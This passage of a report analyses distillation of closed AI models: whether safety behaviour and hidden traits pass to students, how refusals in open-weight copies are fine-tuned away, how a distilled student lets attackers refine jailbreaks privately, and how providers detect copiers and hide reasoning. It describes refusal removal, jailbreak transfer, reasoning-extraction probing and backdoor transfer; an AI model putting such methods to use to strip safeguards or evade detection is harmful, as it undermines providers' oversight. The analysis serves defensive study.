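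The researchers tested how well the models' caution lasted by fine-tuning them on school mathematics problems and then attacking them with standard sets of harmful requests. The fine-tuning raised the attacks' success rate by an average of 11.58 percentage points in models given ordinary refusal training, and by 5.00 points in the 1.7-billion-parameter student that had learned from SafeLM. The student also scored 48.20 percent on general tasks, compared with 27.42 percent for SafeLM. The researchers could also use SafeLM to teach larger Llama models by aligning the two models' vocabularies.

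An outsider who copies a closed model can't easily use this method with that model as the teacher, because it requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, which closed models' APIs don't usually provide. But a developer could copy skills from the closed model and then caution from a small open one such as SafeLM. The student's developer therefore decides how cautious the student will be, and the closed model's provider can't assume that it will be cautious or that it won't.

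### What open release adds

Even if a student refuses harmful requests as reliably as its teacher when its developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads it can train the refusals out. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on just 10 examples through OpenAI's service, for less than $0.20. OpenAI could respond by checking its customers' training data more carefully, but the developer of an open-weight model can't check the data because the training happens on someone else's computer.

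Later research helps explain why refusals are so easy to remove. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) cites a finding that a single pattern of internal activity controls refusal in several open models, and that suppressing it stops the models from refusing. Shang and colleagues say refusals are fragile because most refusal training is small and changes an already finished model only slightly. Their own method made caution more durable, but they tested it with ordinary mathematics training, which weakens refusals by accident. Someone trying to remove refusals would choose training data for that purpose.

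Once one person publishes a version of the model without refusals, people with no technical skill can download it. Refusals in an open-weight student therefore mainly affect people who use the model as released. They may discourage an impulsive user or a child, but a safety case is usually about someone with a plan, and that person only has to find the altered version.

When people run a model privately, its developer also can't see how they use it. Anthropic could describe researchers redesigning toxins with Claude because the requests passed through its servers. If the same researchers ran Kimi K3 on their own machines, Moonshot would have no record of it. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can keep logs and apply their own filters. But someone with harmful plans can avoid those hosts if they can pay for enough hardware to run the model.

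Finally, a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model. The developer can delete the download page or publish a safer version, but people who already have copies can keep using them. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example safety case promises a correction within a month, which nobody who publishes weights can do. If testers discover a year after release that a student model can help with a biological weapon, the existing copies will still be able to help.

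### Traits hidden in harmless data

A closed model might also have a flaw that its provider hasn't noticed, such as a bias or a harmful goal that shows only in rare situations. If the flaw showed in the answers, a student could learn it by ordinary imitation, and someone reading the data might catch it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a trait can also pass to a student through data that seem unrelated to it.

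Researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned an ordinary copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl 12 percent of the time before this training and more than 60 percent of the time afterwards. Lists from a model that hadn't been told to love owls didn't have this effect.

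More worrying traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure computer code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the rest still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 percent of ordinary questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. The rate was below 1 percent for students of normal teachers.

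Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and a small change $\delta$ gives the teacher its trait. Let $J(x)$ record how much each of the model's outputs on input $x$ changes when each weight changes. On that input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J(x)\delta$. If the student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

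$$\Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\big]\,\delta$$

Multiplying this change by the teacher's shows whether the two point the same way:

$$\delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert J(x)\,\delta\rVert^2\big] \ge 0$$

The result is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The student's weights therefore never move away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, and they usually move towards it, whatever the inputs are about, even if they are lists of numbers. The proof covers only a single small step and a small $\delta$, so the evidence that the effect survives real training comes from the experiments.

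The result depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting point. The expression becomes a square because the same $J(x)$ appears in it twice, once for the teacher's change and once for the student's. If the two models have different base weights, each has its own $J(x)$, and the product can be positive, negative or close to zero. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that traits mostly failed to pass between models with different bases, but did pass between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, note that those two share a starting point despite their different later training.

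This condition usually protects students of closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' base weights private, so an outsider has to start from another base, such as Qwen, Llama or one of its own. The protection would fail if someone stole a closed model's base weights, or if a provider published an open-weight model built on the same base as a closed one. It also doesn't cover smaller models that a provider distils for its own customers, if they share the teacher's base.

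### How strict the shared-base condition is

Prasanna and his co-authors, who work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested the condition with more complicated traits. They used 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to have a secret habit, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and to deny having it. They trained a student on each version's answers to ordinary chat prompts, then asked the students directly about hidden goals.

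| Model under questioning | Average rate of confession |
|---|---|
| The secretive teachers | 22% |
| Students built on Llama-3.3-70B, the teachers' own base | 65% |
| Students built on Llama-3.1-70B, with the same pretraining but different later training | 63% |
| Students built on Llama-3.1-8B, a separate and smaller base | 18% |

Students with the same pretrained base as their teacher learned about its secret habit but learned less of its tendency to conceal it. One of the 14 habits tested was becoming more cheerful over a long conversation. The training data contained only single replies, which can't show such a change, but students of that teacher still reported having the habit more than 80 percent of the time. Students of a teacher with no secret habit rarely reported any of the 14.

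The drop to 18 percent supports the shared-base condition, but the 8-billion-parameter model is also much smaller, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes. Each student's reported rate is the highest it reached at any point in training. An outsider copying a closed model would probably see even less transfer, because these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 20 most likely tokens at each position, and they generally confessed less often when trained on text alone.

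Simpler traits can cross between model families, however. In a second set of experiments, Prasanna and colleagues told a Qwen model to love a particular animal, had it answer chat prompts and mathematics problems, and removed every answer that mentioned the animal or anything close to it. After training on the remaining answers, Llama-3.3-70B named that animal as its favourite 34 percent of the time, averaged over three animals. The researchers suspect that such a preference crosses more easily because it is simple, and that Llama may have become more likely to produce the animal's name without acquiring a preference. They also cite work by Draganov and colleagues (2026) in which even backdoors, behaviours that appear only when a particular trigger is present, passed between families despite attempts to filter or paraphrase the data.

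The shared-base condition therefore makes hidden transfer less likely without ruling it out. An unnoticed flaw in a provider's model probably won't spread intact to every copy, but the provider can't use the theorem to prove this. The most dangerous possibility, a complicated harmful goal together with the ability to hide it, also has the least evidence, because Prasanna and colleagues say no test model yet reliably evades audits through strategic reasoning.

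Whether a hidden trait passes over also depends on how the student is trained. When the researchers replaced 16,000 different examples with 1,000 examples repeated 16 times, the animal preference fell from 34 to 2 percent, and the student did just as well at mathematics. They don't know why, but suggest that the student memorised the repeated wording and so learned less of the hidden signal. Companies that copy closed models with small, carefully chosen sets of reasoning traces may get some of this protection by accident, but companies that train once on millions of exchanges would not.

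### Jailbreaks that work on both models

Training on a teacher's answers makes the student process text more like the teacher does, and this can expose the teacher to attack. Angell, Brinkmann and He compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on more than 10,000 known jailbreak prompts. A jailbreak that worked well on one model was more likely to work on another if the two had similar internal representations of harmless prompts.

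They then used distillation to make models more similar. In three teacher-student pairs, with teachers of 7 to 27 billion parameters, they trained a student from a different model family on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They never sent the teacher a harmful request. To keep the student from losing its tendency to refuse, they added about 5,000 examples of refusals it had written.

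In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, whether they were already known or the researchers had developed them on the student. Similarity rose most for the largest of the three teachers, Gemma-2 27B, from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 means that two models group the same prompts together. Distilling one Llama model into a smaller one hardly changed their similarity, perhaps because models in one family are already about as alike as their sizes allow.

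Angell and colleagues compared each student with its own earlier version, but not with a student trained on a third model's answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect was specific to the teacher. All the teachers were open-weight models without separate filters, and they were far smaller than today's leading closed models. The result is therefore good evidence that the effect exists, but weak evidence of how large it would be if the teacher were a model such as Claude.

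If the effect is large, a student model would also weaken the safeguards against people who use the provider's own service. An attacker who has the student model can do most of the trial and error on a private machine, where nobody sees the failed attempts or bans anyone, and then try only the successful jailbreaks on the provider's service. Testers without a student model would then overestimate how long the safeguards delay attackers, and Clymer and colleagues' example safety case relies on that delay.

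The student is less useful for attacking classifiers that run outside the closed model, because the student's developer never had access to them and the student doesn't imitate them. Angell and colleagues recommend external safeguards for this reason, and because a provider can inspect and upgrade them separately from the model. A jailbreak developed on the student would still have to get both the request and the answer past those classifiers, so a provider is most vulnerable to this kind of attack when it relies mainly on the model's own refusals.

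## What providers do to prevent copying, and how well it works

Providers forbid unauthorised distillation in their terms of service, try to keep copiers from getting accounts, and look for copiers among their customers. They also hide or alter the text most useful for training. Each measure makes copying harder, but companies have found ways around most of them. Researchers disagree about how to tell whether a defence has worked.

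### Terms of service

The terms that customers accept before using OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's services all forbid using them to build competing models, though the wording differs. In 2025, OpenAI's terms prohibited using output to develop models that compete with its own. Its business terms allowed a few exceptions, such as training a classifier for a customer's internal use. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited using its service to build a competing product or train a competing model, or helping anyone else do so. Google's terms for the Gemini API prohibited using the service to develop competing models or trying to replicate the models behind it. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic wrote that developing competing models with Claude "already violates our Terms of Service".

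What these bans cover depends heavily on what counts as competing. A hospital that uses GPT's answers to train a small model for sorting its own records may be within OpenAI's terms, but a company that uses them to train and publish a general-purpose assistant violates those terms.

A contract also generally binds only the people who agreed to it. When ChatGPT users posted their conversations on ShareGPT, anyone could download them without accepting OpenAI's terms. Similarly, a company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the provider's terms, though the reseller has probably broken them. Even a buyer with its own account could argue that the ban covers only what it does with the service as a customer. If a buyer encouraged the reseller to break its agreement, the provider might have legal claims against the buyer that don't depend on the terms.

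A provider's terms of service mostly restrain companies that the provider could sue or that need its service for other work. The terms also let the provider close an account without proving that anyone trained a model on its models' answers.

### Accounts and regional limits

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so those companies buy access through resellers known as "transfer stations". According to Anthropic, these services open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. They also use stolen API keys. Identity checks can't stop this, because each key belongs to a real customer who has already passed the checks.

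In February, Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, spread across its own API and other companies' cloud platforms. By October, it had described networks that control hundreds of thousands of accounts, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, the types that fraudsters had exploited most.

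Banning accounts slows a network down but doesn't necessarily stop it. Alibaba allegedly reached Claude through two pools of accounts, and quickly moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese companies automatically reroute requests when a provider blocks one route.

### Finding a campaign spread over many accounts

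A provider could look for accounts that send unusually many requests, but a large campaign can keep each account's share small. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) relays enough of Anthropic's figures to work out rough averages:

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Busiest day | Almost 3 million | Over 3,500 | Up to 860 |
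| Zhipu | Ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Moonshot | Ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The averages hold only if every account was active throughout the period, which is unlikely because the companies rotated accounts. Even so, almost any customer could send six requests in a day, and a programmer working with a coding agent might send several hundred.

The provider therefore has to link accounts to one another. In February, Anthropic said DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. It also gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. One such request is unremarkable, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data. The American agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately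 use their full allowance and for subscriptions used far more than one person would use them. They also want providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare records, because copiers spread their requests across several companies.

Repetition is a weaker sign of distillation when a company forwards its own customers' requests, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did, because those requests are ordinary traffic. Resellers also mix distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

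The speed of detection also matters. Javaheri and colleagues judged from public reports that providers were finding campaigns only after the fact. Anthropic has since said that it sometimes bans accounts less than two hours after an operation begins, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*. A campaign running at Alibaba's peak rate could still collect about 250,000 exchanges in two hours.

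### Hiding the reasoning

Reasoning traces are especially useful for training, so Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show customers a summary instead. This stops anyone from saving the traces as they arrive, but copiers have tried to make the models reveal them. Anthropic says that one company sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique. Most failed, but the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign.

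The newer defences Anthropic described in October restrict who can reuse a trace. According to KultureGeek, older Claude models with weaker protections can no longer read the traces of recent ones, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organisation that made the original request can use the trace. Two classifiers also screen for attempts to extract reasoning. People inside and outside the company tested them, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found.

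These measures leave the model's answers visible. The answer to a mathematics problem may show little of the work behind it, but a coding agent's visible output includes the commands it ran, the files it changed and how it responded to errors. A copier can learn a good deal about how the agent works from this output without seeing its private reasoning.

A provider could hide more of its model's output, but honest customers would lose the same information. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a mathematical proof. A copier might ask for the same proof to use as training data, and a version with missing steps would be less useful to both.

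### Altering and marking the answers

The American agencies recommend "subtly" changing the answers that suspected copiers receive, to make them less useful for training. They also say that Chinese companies evaluate the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures. Adding occasional mistakes probably wouldn't achieve much, since s1 became much better at mathematics even though almost half of its training solutions were wrong. In mathematics and coding, a copier can also check many answers automatically and discard those that fail.

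A provider can instead alter its text to make copying easier to prove. A common kind of watermark uses the preceding words and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose tokens from the favoured part. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how often the favoured tokens appear. Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, found that students trained on watermarked text pick up a weak form of the same preference. A simple test for it is

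$$z = \frac{G - \gamma n}{\sqrt{n\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens tested, $G$ is how many of them are favoured, and $\gamma$ is the share of the vocabulary that the watermark favours at each step. If $\gamma$ is 0.25, an unrelated model should choose about 2,500 favoured tokens out of 10,000. If a suspected student chooses 2,700, $z$ is 4.6, a score that an unrelated model would reach by chance only about twice in a million tests. The tester has to count repeated phrases only once, or a model's habits of wording could produce a false result. With access to the student's weights, Sander and colleagues could detect the watermark even when only 5 percent of the training text carried it, with a probability of less than one in 100,000 that an unrelated model would score as high by chance.

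Watermarks stay in text when it is resold, so they can help detect copying by buyers who never had an account or accepted any terms, though they don't prevent it. They are less useful for showing intent. OpenAI answers reached DeepSeek's V3 through ordinary web pages, and a watermark in those answers could have shown up in V3 whether or not anyone at DeepSeek had collected them deliberately. Rewording the text before training can also weaken the watermark.

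### Choosing words that teach badly

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) designed *Antidistillation Sampling* to make answers harmful to a student while keeping them useful to a reader. The provider usually doesn't know which model a copier will train, so the method uses a small model of the provider's own as a stand-in. At each step, it chooses the next token $v$ with a probability proportional to

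$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\log p_T(v \mid c)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(v \mid c)\right), \qquad \Delta(v \mid c) = \nabla L(\phi)\cdot\nabla \log p_\phi(v \mid c)$$

The symbols are these:

- $c$ is the prompt and everything the teacher has written so far.
- $p_T$ is the teacher's probability for the token, and $\tau$ is the temperature.
- $\phi$ is the stand-in's weights, and $p_\phi$ is its probability for the token.
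- $L(\phi)$ is the stand-in's loss on the task the provider wants to protect, such as mathematics.
- $\nabla$ gives the direction in weight space in which a quantity rises fastest.
- $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method alters the answers.

Fine-tuning on a token moves a student's weights in the direction that makes that token more likely, $\nabla \log p_\phi(v \mid c)$. A small step of size $\eta$ in that direction changes the loss on the protected task by about $\eta\,\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is positive, learning the token makes the stand-in worse at the task, so the method favours that token. With $\lambda$ at 0.05, if two tokens are equally plausible but one has a $\Delta$ that is 10 higher, that token becomes about 1.65 times as likely as the other.

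Computing a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. Savani and colleagues use an approximation instead:

$$\Delta(v \mid c) \approx \frac{\log p_{\phi + \epsilon\nabla L(\phi)}(v \mid c) - \log p_\phi(v \mid c)}{\epsilon}$$

The provider keeps two copies of the stand-in and shifts the weights of one a small distance, set by $\epsilon$, in the direction that makes it worse at the task. A token gets a higher score if the worse copy assigns it a higher probability than the original does. The provider has to run two small models alongside the teacher, which adds a manageable amount of compute.

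The calculation shows which tokens would harm the stand-in model, but a copier's student has different weights, so training on the same token may affect it differently. The method also makes the teacher's own answers worse, because it sometimes doesn't choose the best token. Experiments are needed to show whether it harms students enough to justify the teacher's worse answers.

### What happens after reinforcement learning

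Javaheri and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, argue that researchers have tested defences against distillation on an unrealistic opponent. Researchers usually measure the student model immediately after distillation, but a capable company would go on to train it with reinforcement learning.

To see how much this matters, the researchers trained several models with each method. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on three sets of mathematics problems. They lacked the resources to run reinforcement learning after distillation on models above 3 billion parameters.

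| Student | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
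| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B was the only model for which distillation alone did better than reinforcement learning. It often wrote Python code and then made up the code's output. Reinforcement learning made this more frequent, while training on the teacher's worked solutions, which contained no code, eliminated it.

Distilling before reinforcement learning helped every model that received both, compared with reinforcement learning alone. The gain was more than 6 points for Gemma and Llama, but at most 1.3 points for the Qwen models.

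The researchers explain the benefit in terms of repeated attempts. A model that has a chance $p$ of solving a problem on each attempt has a $1-(1-p)^k$ chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts. If distillation raises $p from almost zero to 2 percent, the model has about a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, which gives reinforcement learning successes to reward. A defence may therefore make a student score much lower on accuracy after distillation but leave it with enough occasional successes to catch up later.

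The team tested this idea on antidistillation sampling. They altered the teacher's reasoning traces at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own accuracy by about 10, 30 and 86 percent, then trained students on the altered traces. The two models' scores aren't directly comparable, because the team used different teachers and problems.

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after distillation | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after reinforcement learning | Llama-3.2-3B, after distillation | Llama-3.2-3B, after reinforcement learning |
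|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Unaltered | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Altered, teacher 10% worse | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Altered, teacher 30% worse | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Altered, teacher 86% worse | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

With Qwen, the defence appeared to work until reinforcement learning closed the gap, and the researchers conclude that reinforcement learning can break the defence. But the Qwen student trained on unaltered traces was only 0.3 points ahead of one that had no teacher, so the defence had almost no benefit to remove.

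The Llama experiment is a better test because copying still added 3.6 points there after reinforcement learning. The defence held, and students trained on altered traces finished 2 to 3 points below the one that had no teacher. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that antidistillation sampling can sometimes work, though they suspect that these students simply had a worse teacher.

They also doubt that any provider would accept a 10 percent loss of accuracy. That objection is strongest if the provider alters every customer's answers. The American agencies recommend altering only the answers given to suspected copiers, which would spare most customers but would work only if the provider could find the copiers first.

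### Tests on deployed models

The researchers also tested the most widely used defence, which is to return summaries instead of full reasoning. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers and Llama-3.2-3B as the student. Students trained on information that customers can ordinarily see still gained much of the benefit. After reinforcement learning, they did about as well on hard problems as students trained on the hidden traces of Claude and GPT. The researchers had no hidden traces from Gemini to compare. Without the summaries, the students gained nothing from distillation, so the improvement came from the closed models.

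This result casts doubt on Anthropic's August tests of paraphrased reasoning, since some of the protection they found might disappear after reinforcement learning.

The evidence is limited to small student models and mathematics. Javaheri and colleagues didn't test the companies' most capable models, partly for safety reasons. In an experiment with an open-weight teacher, full traces gave students a small advantage once they had a second round of training, so hiding the traces may still hinder a persistent copier somewhat. Students that learned from summaries also sometimes did worse on easy problems. The researchers told all three companies about their findings, and the companies approved publication.

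Two other papers from 2026 also examine what it takes to defeat a defence. *What does it mean to break a distillation defense?* (Libon and colleagues) discusses how this depends on assumptions about the attacker. *The distillation game* (Allouah and colleagues) studies attackers who adapt to the defence they face. According to Javaheri and colleagues, neither group continued training the student models after distillation.

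A convincing test would continue through reinforcement learning and include two comparison students, one trained on unprotected answers and one trained without a closed teacher. If those two score about the same, as they did with the small Qwen model, the test can't show whether the defence works.

### The reported fall of up to 99 percent

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" that its new methods cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent. News reports in October 2026 described this as a reduction in distillation attacks of up to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes a more exact measure from the company, which says "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is now 10 to 100 times lower.

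Anthropic therefore counted the pieces of reasoning that copiers extracted. That number could fall even if copiers made as many attempts, collected as many ordinary answers and trained equally good models. The range is also wide, since copiers would still extract ten times as much reasoning after a 90 percent fall as after a 99 percent fall.

Anthropic made the measurement itself, on its own platform, and can count only the extraction it detects. If a company found a method the classifiers missed, the reported total would fall even as the company collected more. Anthropic says it found too little extraction to measure on some days, according to CNN Chile, but it also says it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences. Copiers may have moved to another provider, as Zhipu allegedly did when Fable's cyber safeguards hindered it.

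Even a 99 percent reduction could leave a lot of data. In its September report, Anthropic attributed roughly 200 million exchanges to Chinese companies, and 1 percent of that is 2 million. If the true reduction were 90 percent, 20 million exchanges would be left. By comparison, DeepSeek trained its R1 distillations on about 800,000 examples, and s1 was trained on 1,000.

This comparison is crude because Anthropic's percentage refers to reasoning tokens, while the 200 million counts requests and answers, many of which may have contained no extracted reasoning. In a coding session, one exchange may be a single step in a long task, whereas each of s1's examples was a carefully chosen, complete solution. The total also combines exchanges from several companies that collected data over different periods, and one percent of Xiaomi's share would be only 4,000 exchanges.

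The small datasets may also make copying look easier than it is for a leading developer. A company trying to keep up with Claude would want new examples for many skills, generated by a better model than the open-weight ones it can already use freely.

The reduction might delay such a company more than it limits what the company eventually gets. From May to July, Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day, so it could collect 800,000 in half a day. At 10 percent of that rate it would need about five days, and at 1 percent about seven weeks. Seven weeks is a substantial delay when open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, although Alibaba could meanwhile use the data it had already collected.

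### Costs to honest customers

Anthropic says that its extraction classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. Even at that rate, legitimate requests can make up a large share of what it blocks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, and the classifier catches 95 percent of these attempts while wrongly blocking 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. Out of a million requests, it would block 950 extraction attempts and 999 legitimate requests. The one-in-1,000 figure is invented, because Anthropic hasn't published the real proportion.

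Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests in areas where it estimates the false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent. This makes repeated probing more expensive, but honest customers may also pay for requests blocked by mistake. Some developers had to update their software to work with the new restrictions. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Anthropic also turned away "significant revenue" and trillions of tokens of traffic from copiers' networks.

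The regional limits push people in excluded countries towards resellers, and so help create a market in the transcripts that Anthropic wants to keep away from other developers.

Customers may not be able to tell when a safeguard affects them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it announced safeguards that would make the model less helpful for developing competing models and would do so without telling the user. The methods included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. Willison found the company's justification inadequate and believed this was the first time Anthropic had announced silent interventions of this kind.

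These hidden safeguards weren't aimed at distillation, and Anthropic said its measures against distillation would remain visible. The dispute is still relevant because the American agencies' advice to alter the answers given to suspected copiers would involve the same kind of secrecy. A customer wrongly suspected of copying might get worse code and spend days looking for a mistake in their own work. If the refusal were visible, that customer could appeal it, but a copier would also learn which of its 12,000 techniques to abandon.

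## How developers' safety documents and the law treat distilled copies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework listing the dangers they watch for and the protections they think those dangers require. They also publish reports on their models, called risk reports or system cards, which are the closest thing the public has to a safety case for a leading closed model. These documents cover the theft of a model's weights far more than the training of copies on its answers, and lawmakers have also mostly focused on theft.

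### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Section 5.1.1 of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which covers the company's models up to 15 July, is about distillation. The section comes under "acceleration dynamics", according to a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. That heading covers the ways Anthropic speeds up AI development at other companies, such as through research ideas that spread and commercial success that attracts investment. Anthropic did not put distillation under any of the four threats the report rates: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research, and the production of known and of novel chemical or biological weapons.

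The stated reason for preventing distillation is nevertheless safety, since a student model might have the original's dangerous capabilities without its safeguards. But distillation has no rating of its own, and its place in the report doesn't make clear how much it contributes to the ratings for biological weapons.

Anthropic defines a distillation attack as the unauthorised, systematic extraction of a model's transcripts to train a separate model. The attacker must also have got around controls such as regional limits, in violation of the company's usage policy. This definition depends on how someone obtained the data, not on what the student can do. It fits Alibaba's alleged campaign well. It would not cover a developer who trained on conversations users posted publicly, and it might not cover an American customer who broke the terms from an ordinary account, even though either could produce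 an equally dangerous student.

The section's evidence is the fine-tuning test described earlier. In that test, the defences clearly reduced student models' gains in coding and cyber-offence, but did not consistently reduce their gains in biology. Javaheri and colleagues criticise the test for stopping before reinforcement learning.

ai.rud.is describes how the defences work. One is the familiar practice of showing customers a summary of the model's reasoning, which Anthropic has done by default since Claude Opus 4. The other deals with "connector text", the remarks an agent makes between one use of a tool and the next, which can reveal much of its reasoning. When such a passage is between 50 and 500 tokens long, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rewrites it as a shorter paraphrase.

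On 15 July, Anthropic was rewriting connector text only for Claude Fable 5, and a bug had weakened this newer defence on one part of the service for a few days after the model's launch. Anthropic later said that the Chinese campaigns of that spring and summer had targeted its Opus models, so the defence protected a model that the copiers were mostly not using. It also described its defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

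Even a perfect result on this test would show only how much the defences reduce a student's improvement. A safety case must also establish whether the student is still good enough to help someone cause a catastrophe. Anthropic tests students for offensive cyber capability, but this is not one of the four threats in the report, so a bad result would not change any rating.

The defences also have a drawback for safety. Mowshowitz, who supports them, points out that they make it harder for people outside the company to see what the model is thinking and doing.

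### A commitment that Anthropic dropped

An early version of Anthropic's framework for catastrophic risks included a commitment to protect models against distillation attacks, according to the record of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The commitment was part of the security standard for AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), the company's basic set of protections. Anthropic removed it in October 2024, explaining that distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but that models under ASL-2 had not yet reached potentially harmful levels of capability.

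Anthropic began applying its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that a new model had reached the capability level that requires them. By the company's own reasoning, distillation should then have become a concern again. But the version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 mentions distillation only in its record of past changes.

The current policy describes the argument that Anthropic thinks any leading developer should be able to make. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument is that neither "product surfaces" (the services through which people use the model) nor "theft of model weights" will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons, the argument is the same but concerns better-resourced groups.

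Someone who downloads an open-weight student isn't using Anthropic's service and hasn't stolen Claude's weights, so a developer could make the recommended argument in full without mentioning distillation. The policy also calls for measures against "unauthorized access" to models, which could cover the fraudulent accounts used to collect training data but would not cover the people who later use the student.

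According to the record of changes, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop in May 2025, and its reasoning makes this gap harder to explain. It argued that the danger from known weapons came from large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, one that works on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. An open-weight student with the same dangerous skill would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and their access would last longer because Anthropic can fix a jailbreak but can't withdraw someone else's weights.

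### How Anthropic separates its own risk from other companies'

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude and warned that the danger from copies would multiply if they were open-weight. The contents list of its first *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, has two headings on weight security and none on distillation.

The February report distinguishes two ways of measuring risk, and distilled copies don't fit well into either. Marginal risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the risk from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is what the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

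Suppose a company trains an open-weight student model on Claude's answers, and the student can help with a biological weapon. A simple calculation of marginal risk counts the student as another developer's system, so it makes Claude look less dangerous by comparison, even if the student would not have had the skill without Claude. The calculation of absolute risk assumes that every developer has Anthropic's safeguards, so it leaves out the risk from a student released without them.

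The current policy's wording allows a better calculation. It describes marginal analysis as accounting for the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. If a rival model got its dangerous skill from Claude, Anthropic could hardly call that risk unavoidable. To apply the word properly, Anthropic would have to estimate what the rival could have done without Claude.

If Anthropic decides that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, the policy also requires it to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Neither requirement mentions where a competitor's capabilities came from.

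Anthropic's policy requires it to maintain the protections it describes in a Risk Report, or to track and report any noteworthy changes. This covers the defences described in the August report, so if Anthropic stopped paraphrasing Fable's connector text, it should say so.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

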